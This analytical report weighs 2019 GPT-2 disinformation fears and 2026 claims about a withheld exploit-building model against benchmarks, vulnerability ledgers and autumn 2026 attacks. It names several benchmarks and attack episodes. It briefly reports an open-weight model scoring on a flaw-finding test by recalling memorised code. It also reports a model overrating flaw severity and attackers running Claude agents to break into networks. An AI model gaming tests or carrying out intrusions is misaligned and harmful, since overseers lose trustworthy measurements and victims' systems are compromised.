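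To reach readers, text needs accounts, followers or a publication willing to run it, and a language model supplies none of these. Platforms also check much more than wording. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that platforms track how many accounts share an internet address, who is connected to whom, and when messages go out. A network of fake accounts can fail those checks however well its posts are written. The Iranian operation of 2026 got around the problem by persuading real outlets to publish its articles.

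Writing was also a small part of the cost of spreading disinformation. Zellers and colleagues observed in 2019 that people wrote most online disinformation by hand. Someone has to write a false article only once, however many people read it, so a free machine-written version saves little per reader. GPT-2 could help most with work that needed a lot of varied text, such as spam or fake reviews.

Unlike an article, a conversation takes up more of the persuader's time with each extra person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid laypeople £12 an hour, at which rate a typical 14-minute chat costs £2.80 and 100,000 chats cost £280,000. A chatbot removes most of that expense. The fact that people can write articles cheaply is therefore a good reason to doubt the early fears about machine-written articles, but not to dismiss chatbots. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political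 campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for such conversations.

GPT-2's immigration stories did not persuade anyone, but this is only partly reassuring because some propagandists may have aims other than changing minds. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain point out that Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to deepen existing divisions in 2016. They also worry that people could produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. An experiment that measures changes of opinion after one article would miss both effects.

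### Was the 2019 claim wrong?

OpenAI's claim about GPT-2's capability was right, with some qualifications. The model could write news that many readers believed, especially when a person supplied the opening and discarded the failed attempts. If the warning meant that GPT-2 could change political opinions, it was several years premature. In the experiments by Kreps, McCain and Brundage, GPT-2's stories did little to change readers' policy views. The strong evidence of persuasion comes from much better models, mostly when they converse with people.

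But neither ability determined how much harm would follow. A propagandist in 2019 could already get credible articles from human writers and still had to find readers for them. The Cornell results therefore gave good reason to raise estimates of GPT-2's capability but little reason to expect a wave of successful propaganda. Today's chatbots would justify a larger change in expected harm, because they can hold conversations that each used to require a paid person, but their operators still have to get people to start talking to them.

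## Tests of what the withheld cyber model could do

Claims about hacking are easier to check than claims about convincing prose, because a computer can confirm whether an exploit works. In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward at both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits for them. Later tests support the claim about exploits well. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker, mainly because the organisations that got the model also began searching much harder.

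### Building exploits

Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that no public test of exploit building was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Two harder tests had appeared by that month. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built one of them, ExploitBench, from 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. Software then checks the result for 16 capabilities an attacker might want, arranged in five tiers. The top tier is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code and amounts to taking over a browser tab.

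Every model in the test could trigger the flaws, but few got much further. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached that tier, on 2 flaws, with the help of its developer's own software. (Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* gives the counts as 18 and 1, perhaps because it leaves out the runs in which the test software nudged models to keep working.) The Decoder identifies the second model as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and gives average scores of 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. It also says Mythos Preview was very expensive to run. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

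The flaws and some of the exploits for them were already public, so a model might have remembered an answer from its training data. But Mythos Preview seems to have done more than remember in at least one case, when it wrote a nearly perfectly reliable exploit for a 2023 flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the plan the model used, but dismissed it as too complex.

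The other new test, ExploitGym, covers 898 old flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used programs. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for 157 of them, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model in February. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Standard security defences were switched off in these runs. However, the ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so 157 is roughly a quarter of the flaws that could be exploited.

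Both tests give the model a known flaw and measure only what it does next. Anthropic's SCONE-bench also requires the model to find the flaw. Its targets are smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The updated version uses 12 contracts that thieves robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned about the thefts in training. Anthropic compared only Claude models. Mythos Preview was the only one to rob all 12 contracts in simulation, taking a total of $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

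### An index of hacking skill

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building exploits, into an index called Cyber-ECI. It rates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, using the values that best fit all the scores. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

Scores on the index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

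These intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't establish how far apart the two models are. The index averages fifteen tests, but much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four of them: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic created one of the four and ran its own models on two others, so the index is less independent of the company than it may appear. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some tests, though it found that its estimate for ExploitGym made little difference.

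Still, the direct results on ExploitBench are so lopsided that GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to have been as good as the withheld model at building browser exploits. Several people had called the two models equal that spring, and Epoch AI attributes this to two causes.

Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved before training finished, and its results were very close to GPT-5.5's. The version that went to Glasswing's partners on 7 April was much stronger. The early results that people quoted were accurate for the checkpoint, but Anthropic was warning about the stronger version.

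The other cause was that many of the available tests were too easy. In CyberGym, for instance, the model is given a description of a known flaw and has to use it to crash the program. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to use, so even a perfect model would score around 95%. It suspects that the best models had effectively reached that maximum. Two models that score near the maximum may still differ a lot in ability, and nobody could see the gap until ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out.

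### Whole attacks on simulated networks

A real attacker usually has to do more than exploit one flaw. AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers. The model gets an objective and has to find and carry out every step itself. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

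AISI also tested the April version on a second range, called Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. With so few attempts, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can easily try again does not need a high success rate.

AISI's results are more persuasive than Anthropic's own because AISI is a government body with no product to sell. Together with ExploitBench, these results leave little doubt that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. But success on a simulated network doesn't establish that the model could get through the defences of a careful company.

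### Finding flaws

The best models already scored near the maximum on every public test Epoch AI found for finding flaws in source code. The closest substitute was a private Anthropic test that gives a model credit for crashing a program through a flaw it has found. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement is clear but much smaller than the jump in exploit building.

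Tests of discovery can also measure a model's memory of the code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had partly memorised the original code, so it could spot what had changed. This memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the model learned the code in training.

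New discoveries in real software are better evidence in this respect, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that no one had found. Epoch AI counted the CVEs rated high or critical across 21 organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to Glasswing's partners.

But it also coincided with a surge in spending. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use, and OpenAI had its own programme for defenders, Daybreak. A company that runs many more searches will find more flaws even if its tools are no better. The CVE counts are no substitute for a fair comparison, which would give an older model the same code and budget.

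Glasswing's partners generally praised the model. Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said it had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but that claim covered several advanced models, including OpenAI's. The partners had received the model free, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral.

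Older models could find serious flaws. In April, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, published a list of the CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers. It includes 22 Firefox flaws that became public on 24 February, 11 of which have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anthropic first opened an early Mythos Preview to its staff that same day. Mozilla needed time to confirm and repair the flaws before publishing them, so an earlier Claude model almost certainly found them.

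AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, many defenders could get much of the benefit by running cheap models in parallel. However, recognising a flaw in a piece of code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding one in a real program, which may have millions of lines. AISLE also had a commercial reason to play down Mythos Preview. In June it claimed that its own system was outperforming the model in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AISLE does have a real record of finding flaws. An OpenSSL flaw on VulnCheck's list is credited to two AISLE researchers and one from Anthropic.

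The result least favorable to Anthropic came from curl, a data-transfer program that developers have audited unusually heavily. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Project Glasswing. Only one of the five problems Mythos Preview reported was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counts three false positives and one ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, wrote that he saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found better or more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

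Epoch AI infers that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have. Alternatively, curl may have had few flaws left to find after so much auditing, which would make it a poor program for comparing tools. Curl is also only one program, and Stenberg's experience is better evidence against a dramatic leap in capability than against a moderate one.

Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. It thought the main improvements were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A plausible reason for the drop in false positives is that a model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Both improvements could matter a great deal because people have to review whatever the model reports.

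### Counting Glasswing's findings

By late summer, Anthropic had reported a total of 26,153 findings, or suspected flaws, for Project Glasswing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) tried to reconcile this number with Anthropic's public ledger. After nearly five months, he had more to count than in April, when only 40 CVEs credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators and just one explicitly named Glasswing.

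| Status in the ledger | Findings | Share of the 26,153 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 191 | 0.7% |
| Duplicate | 2 | 0.01% |
| **Total in the ledger** | **2,736** | **10.5%** |

The other 90% of the findings had not reached the ledger, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic attributes the delay to the human review that each finding needs before it goes to a maintainer, which is a reasonable excuse. The delay also meant that somebody had already fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

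Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were genuine because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The ledger is so far consistent with the claim, since withdrawals and duplicates make up 9% of it, about what a 91.4% rate would produce. But the claim can hold only if nearly all of the 2,096 findings still waiting for a fix are real, and some of them may be false findings that maintainers haven't yet rejected.

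The evidence on severity is worse for Anthropic. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Maintainers may underrate problems in their own software, but a gap this wide casts some doubt on Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview was good at judging severity. The model may have judged severity better than earlier models did and still exaggerated it.

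Some of Anthropic's published totals also disagree. Its dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202. Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the records and that people didn't check them carefully enough. He still considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws. His figures show how slowly findings led to repairs, but they can't show how many of the unpublished findings are genuine.

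### How close the open models came

AISI's estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind is based partly on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from beginner to expert, with five attempts at each task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as the strongest models of four months earlier. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a February model, implies the same gap. CAISI then found that another open model, Kimi K3, had overtaken GLM-5.2.

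GLM-5.3 came out after AISI had made its estimate. In an assessment published on 17 September and quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. KrASIA reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, though the two models share a base model and differ only in later training. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at building exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

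If Z.ai used the benchmark's usual scoring, which gives partial credit for each of the 16 capabilities, its figures can go next to the earlier ones:

| Model | Average ExploitBench score | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 5.51 out of 16, from The Decoder |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | 62% | 9.90 out of 16, from The Decoder |
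| Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Z.ai |

GLM-5.3 is therefore much closer to the model that Anthropic withheld in April than to the stronger one that approved users got in June.

Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them deeply. The claim about finding flaws deserves some suspicion, though. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, and Epoch AI considers the test too easy to separate the best models.

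GLM-5.3 seems to be further behind on longer attacks. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring several dependent steps in a simulated network. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. A scenario counts as completed even if the model failed it on other tries, so its success rate per attempt was at most 23% (three of 13). If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 was behind both Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 29.2% of attempts on Irregular's benchmark, and Mythos 5, which succeeded in 36.7%.

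This helps explain why Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on the full Cyber-ECI, while Anthropic found it nearly level with Mythos Preview on browser exploits.

### Fifty exploits and fifty-six

Anthropic's own comparison on ExploitBench did the most to make GLM-5.3 look like an open Mythos Preview. Blanco reported that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12.2%), while Mythos Preview produced 56 in the same number of attempts (13.7%).

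Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The 95% interval extends about 4.6 points either side of the observed difference, from 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time.

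However, the attempts were probably not independent. ExploitBench has 41 vulnerabilities and each model made 410 attempts, so each almost certainly had ten attempts per vulnerability. Repeated attempts at the same vulnerability give less information than attempts at different ones, because a model can exploit some easily and fails at others every time. If ten attempts at one vulnerability gave only as much information as two independent attempts, the margin of error would more than double, to about 10 points.

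The May results suggest that the problem is milder than that. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of 41 flaws, or 51%. This is much higher than the 13.7% success rate because it includes every flaw that the model fully exploited in any of six runs. A model with a 13.7% chance on every flaw in each run would succeed at least once on about 24 of them. Since 21 is not far below 24, Mythos Preview's successes were probably spread over many flaws, and the true margin of error is likely to be nearer 5 points than 10. This assumes that the two tests used similar settings and the same definition of success. Both models also faced the same flaws, so comparing them flaw by flaw could reduce the error further.

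These results don't prove that the models are equally good, since Mythos Preview could still be considerably better, or GLM-5.3 slightly better. Anthropic also has mixed interests in a close result, which makes its own model look less special but supports its prediction that dangerous capabilities would spread and its complaint about Z.ai's weak safeguards. But the result is in line with Z.ai's scores, and Z.ai had no reason to help Anthropic make its case.

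GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are hard to tell apart in the like-for-like test. Their headline figures of 12.2% and 51% have different denominators, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the open model was four times worse.

### The comparison keeps moving

Mythos Preview looked extraordinary in the spring, when testers were comparing it with models that could barely build an exploit. By late June, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. By September, the natural comparison was with a model anyone could download.

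*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on better defences. Uren's main example was Kimi 2.5, an open model that did well on structured security tasks in an independent evaluation. But the same evaluation found it weaker than the closed models at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skills that worried Anthropic. Uren was right about the direction but a little early, since GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap within about two months.

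Mythos Preview remained as good at building exploits during these months, but its lead over what an attacker could get elsewhere shrank, and withholding a model protects that lead. The change gives little reassurance to a company with unpatched software, because the same skill is now available from more places. Someone who concludes in September that Mythos Preview "was never that special" is judging it against models that did not exist when Anthropic made its claim.

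GPT-2 went through the same change more slowly. Clark estimated that the cost of training such a model had fallen to about $500 by 2024, which means it had halved roughly every eight months. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be less than $50 by the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation from one rough estimate. GPT-2 can still write everything it could in 2019, whereas a model that builds exploits loses targets whenever maintainers repair their software. However, the 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger had not yet removed many targets.

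## Records of attacks after the cyber warnings

Records for the first half of 2026 show little sign of the surge in attacks that Anthropic warned of in April, but few people outside the approved organisations had a model like Mythos Preview then. Many more had one by October, when thieves carried out a record cryptocurrency theft and some security firms got more calls for help than they could answer. It is much harder to establish how much of this was caused by AI.

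### January to June 2026

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, checked whether attackers had used flaws found with AI. He combined his own list of Anthropic's discoveries with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and compared the resulting 1,061 flaws with VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is about the usual rate, since VulnCheck's additions to its catalogue in those months, which included flaws of all kinds, equalled 1.4% of the number of new CVEs. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers are unlikely to have used AI-found flaws several times as often as others.

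Anthropic's own discoveries are a much smaller sample. Garrity counted 126 published CVEs from Project Glasswing and could confirm attacks on only one of them. That is 0.8%, which looks low, but it is compatible with very different true rates. Suppose attackers use each flaw with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they use no more than one of the 126 is

(1 − p)¹²⁶ + 126p(1 − p)¹²⁵,

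which equals 2.5% when p is about 4.3%. The chance that they use at least one is 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁶, which equals 2.5% when p is about 0.02%. Those are the two ends of the 95% interval, so the true rate could be anything from almost zero to three times the usual one. Even if Glasswing's flaws were exactly as attractive to attackers as any others, there would be a 47% chance of seeing one attack or none.

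Most people credited with using AI to find a flaw reported it so that it could be fixed, whereas an attacker would keep it secret. Garrity's figures are therefore good evidence about whether defenders' discoveries end up helping attackers, but only indirect evidence about attackers using AI to find flaws themselves, which is what Anthropic feared.

His figures on speed are more useful for that.

| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
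|---|---|---|
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before publication day | 28.93% (2025) | 23.43% |
| Flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication | 196 (2024), 194 (2025) | about 200 |

The share of flaws that attackers used by publication day fell, whereas it should have risen if they were finding many more flaws on their own. The median time attackers took to use a flaw also fell, by a third. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported this as attackers getting much faster, but the number of flaws they used within a month barely changed, so the fall in the median probably comes from flaws that took longer than that. Attackers may have been getting to those sooner, or VulnCheck may have added fewer very old flaws to its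 catalogue than in 2025, which would lower the median even if nobody had sped up.

Attackers also don't seem to have lacked flaws to exploit. New CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. That gap may narrow, because attackers often take months to use a flaw, and many of those from Glasswing had been public for less than 80 days when the period ended.

The main limitation is that the period ended on 30 June, two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. It also included only three days of public access to Fable 5, because of the June suspension. The big programmes for defenders had also barely started. OpenAI's Daybreak and Microsoft's equivalent, MDASH, followed Glasswing only in May, according to CyberScoop. Garrity concluded that AI's effect had been "real but modest" and that people had overhyped it relative to the evidence so far. That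 is a fair reading of his data, but Anthropic had warned that these skills would spread, and that had hardly begun by the end of June.

### The PHP flaws

People in the security industry called the autumn's wave of attacks "Black October", according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026) notes that there is no evidence of a single campaign, despite the name.

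The most public event involved PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a site's server. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, a cloud security company, independently found both. Global Rift reported that Wiz also used advanced AI models. Defenders were therefore the first to report these flaws, and probably the first to find them.

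OpenAI and its partners had spent two months preparing under an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the embargo broke more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a software security company, said he had decided to ship fixed versions of PHP ahead of time, and he apologised to the maintainers for the stress this caused.

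Lorenc's explanation also shows how easily others could have found the problem. On the Friday before the release, his company learned that something was coming in PHP. That night, before it had the details, it found the same issue by using its own testing software and a leading AI model, which it told to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". The PHP Foundation later announced that two critical fixes were on the way. Such notice is safe only if knowing that a flaw exists is little help in finding it, and by October that knowledge may have been enough for anyone with a capable model to find the flaw.

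Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that Amazon had seen attempts to exploit the flaw dating back to 17 October, four days before the fix. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves or heard of it from one of the many people who already knew.

Many website operators acted without waiting for the fix. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, Something Awful closed its forums, and the Netherlands, France, Denmark and Finland took some government sites offline. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, went down for a while. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that staff had seen attacks, used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, and tested the fixes by simulating attacks with models on their own machines. An archive with old software and a small staff might struggle to do this in one night without AI.

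### Two hundred thousand attempts

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws before disclosure and millions within hours afterwards. Hardly any of the attempts worked at first, though figures like these alarmed people. Dozens of experts told Greig that, as of 23 October, they knew of no successful attack. The security company Sophos had reported one and then retracted it. John Hultquist of Google said his team had not confirmed any either, though he thought limited attacks might already be under way and called the threat "very serious".

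The main obstacle was a standard defence called address space layout randomisation, which places the parts of a program at random locations in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. Most of the publicly available exploit code worked only on test machines with unrealistic settings. VulnCheck put considerable effort into building an exploit that got past the defence, which showed that attackers might eventually do the same.

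Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Expel, argued that companies were using "exploitation" to mean two different things. Some meant targeted attacks by skilled, probably state-backed groups, while others were counting every broken script that hit their servers. His own observations matched the second use.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the clearest numbers, because the company runs decoy servers and can see whether attacks on them succeed. Between 21 and 28 October it recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts from 414 internet addresses. Only two succeeded, both on 28 October and from the same address. This success rate is a poor guide to the risk for a real website, because most of the attempts used code that could not have worked on a normally configured server, and because one working exploit used by a skilled attacker matters more than all the other attempts.

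On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had used the PHP flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and get into a network connected to the US government. Cimpanu (2026) also reported in *Belarusian state hackers get on the data-wiping train* that attackers were using them against firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks.

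Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked. He had reviewed the episode the day before in *Weekly Update 527*, where he wrote, "The foretold apocalypse didn't eventuate" (Hunt, 2026). It had taken him days to find even one breach that anyone had reliably traced to PHP2Shell.

Hunt also rejected the idea that defenders had prevented widespread attacks by acting quickly. The internet is full of abandoned sites that nobody patches, and attackers would have taken over huge numbers of them if the flaw had been easy to exploit. Because these sites serve as an unprotected comparison group, this is a better argument than most about why a feared harm did not happen. Data from the company Censys gave it some support. On 22 October, Censys counted over 41 million PHP services on affected versions and only about 1 million on fixed ones, although the first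 number may include some that operators had repaired without changing the version number.

Mowshowitz took the opposite view and compared the response to the work that prevented serious failures from the Y2K bug. Both may be right, but about different attackers. Neglected sites are a good test of whether criminals could hijack machines in bulk, and evidently criminals could not. But a state-backed group has little interest in an abandoned blog, and its targets are more likely to have patched quickly. Hunt's evidence can't show how many of those targets would have lost data if they hadn't patched quickly.

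### GitLab and Alpine Linux

Many organisations use GitLab to store and build their software. In September, Arghire (2026) reported in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers had started using a GitLab flaw one day after it was disclosed. The flaw let them read any file on a GitLab server without logging in.

The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes two later, worse flaws, which GitLab fixed on 12 and 21 October. Each had the maximum severity score of 10 and could let a stranger run code on an organisation's own GitLab server. The second affected versions going back to 2014, but as of 22 October GitLab knew of no attacks using it. A researcher known as joaxcar had reported both flaws and two slightly less severe ones within a month. All four were in the same component, and someone who finds one weak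 spot tends to keep looking there, so the pace may not be a sign of help from AI.

An attacker tried the first of the two on the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, eight days after the fix came out. According to Alpine Linux's unusually detailed *GitLab security incident* (2026), a newly registered user crashed parts of the server eight times on 20 and 21 October and got partway through the exploit in four of those crashes. The attacker had also downloaded Alpine's own build of GitLab, apparently to fit the exploit to it.

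The project's staff found no evidence that the attack had succeeded, but they could not rule it out. They rebuilt the server from scratch and reset every password, and their GitLab did not reopen until 30 October. Upgrading GitLab had not removed the flaw, because the fix was in a separate component that Alpine supplied itself. An attempt that may have failed therefore disrupted a small team for more than a week, a kind of damage that catalogues of exploited flaws do not record.

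### The Binance theft

On 29 October, attackers took about $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to an Atlantic Council estimate that Global Rift cites. That is four times what North Korean hackers took from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. The FBI soon blamed North Korea for the new theft too, as Cimpanu (2026) noted in *Game devs are being extorted with AI game-cloning threats*, but North Korea denied it.

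The attack Binance describes had little to do with software flaws of the kind Mythos Preview finds. The attackers worked for months, using fake job interviews and tampered programming tools to get into one employee's computer, then moving on to the machines of engineers who managed the exchange's wallets. North Korean groups had used similar tricks for years.

The Atlantic Council found no public evidence that AI helped the thieves break in. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said on 28 November that they had used AI to analyse parts of the exchange's source code, which cut months of work to a day. He may know things that investigators have not published. He also has a reason to emphasise how advanced the attackers were, although he admitted that complacency was to blame and that Binance could have prevented the theft. If he is right, AI made one stage much quicker in an operation that still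 depended on deceiving people. He did not identify the model, and the operation ran for months, so it may have started before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### Strain on the people who clean up

Hacked companies often hire incident responders, specialists who remove the intruders and work out what they took. In a Reuters survey of 16 responders, technology companies and insurers, which Global Rift summarises, several reported two to five times their usual caseload in October. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli firm Sygnia, realised on 29 October that the firm had reached its limit. He said it turned away as many companies that day as it had between January and June.

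That comparison is hard to interpret because Segal did not say how many companies it involved. If Sygnia turned away three clients in the first half of the year, turning away three in one day would match it. A victim rejected by one firm will also call several others, which makes a surge look larger than it is.

Sygnia's total number of attacks is more informative. It was three times the October 2025 figure, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). Other firms saw much smaller increases or none, according to Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026). Rapid7 had 41% more incidents, but most were minor and the number of serious breaches held steady. Sophos and Huntress reported no change in the number of breaches.

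These results can all be true because the firms have different clients. A rise concentrated in large companies or in one region would overwhelm some responders and leave others unaffected. The reports of no increase from Sophos and Huntress are still important evidence, because both firms would have noticed if attacks had tripled everywhere, and companies that sell protection have no commercial reason to play down the danger.

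The News International also reported that ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, had more work than they could handle. That would fit if automation had made more break-ins possible but people still had to do some of the later work, perhaps including the negotiations.

### Canada and the state of things in December

The attacks continued after October. On 30 November, the Canadian government said that for several weeks it had been detecting what looked like AI-enabled activity on its networks. The next day, Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that some data had been compromised. The affected systems included the foreign ministry's online service for export permits. The defence minister said that "a few" departments, including his own, were involved. Officials have not named the attackers or described the data.

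Of the cases in these months, the Canadian one comes closest to a government attributing an attack on itself to AI, though the attribution is tentative. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said the techniques were mostly well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly. Officials did not attribute the November technology outages to AI, so those should not count as evidence for the April warning.

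By early December, Anthropic seemed to have been right that attacks would become more frequent, at least for some kinds of victim. Its expectation of severe consequences is harder to judge. A $6 billion theft is severe, but the evidence that AI was essential to it is weak. The PHP flaws had the clearest connection to AI, but the confirmed damage from them was small compared with the number of machines at risk.

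### What attackers use AI for

The most direct evidence of how attackers use AI comes from developers' reports on their own customers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. That period ended just before the announcement of Mythos Preview, so the report provides a baseline for how attackers used weaker models.

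About two thirds of the accounts (67.3%) used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to others inside a network ("lateral movement"). But attackers were shifting towards the later stages of an attack, using Claude less for phishing and more for finding valid accounts on systems they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six.

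Anthropic designed the risk score itself and applied it only to banned accounts it knew enough about to analyse. If its investigators got better at spotting sophisticated users, the share of risky accounts would rise even if the users stayed the same. The direction of change is still plausible, because the models improved a great deal over that year.

The report also bears on whether AI makes unskilled people dangerous, a question GPT-2 left open. In Anthropic's sample, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small gap suggests that Claude supplied much of the technical knowledge. The amateurs who discussed GPT-2 on forums in 2019 got no comparable help, because that model only continued text and could not break into anything for them.

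In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage operation in which a state-backed group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to infiltrate targets around the world with little human direction. The agent exploited flaws, stole credentials and made tactical decisions. This was five months before the Mythos warning, so the mere appearance of largely automated attacks in autumn 2026 can't be attributed to Mythos-class models.

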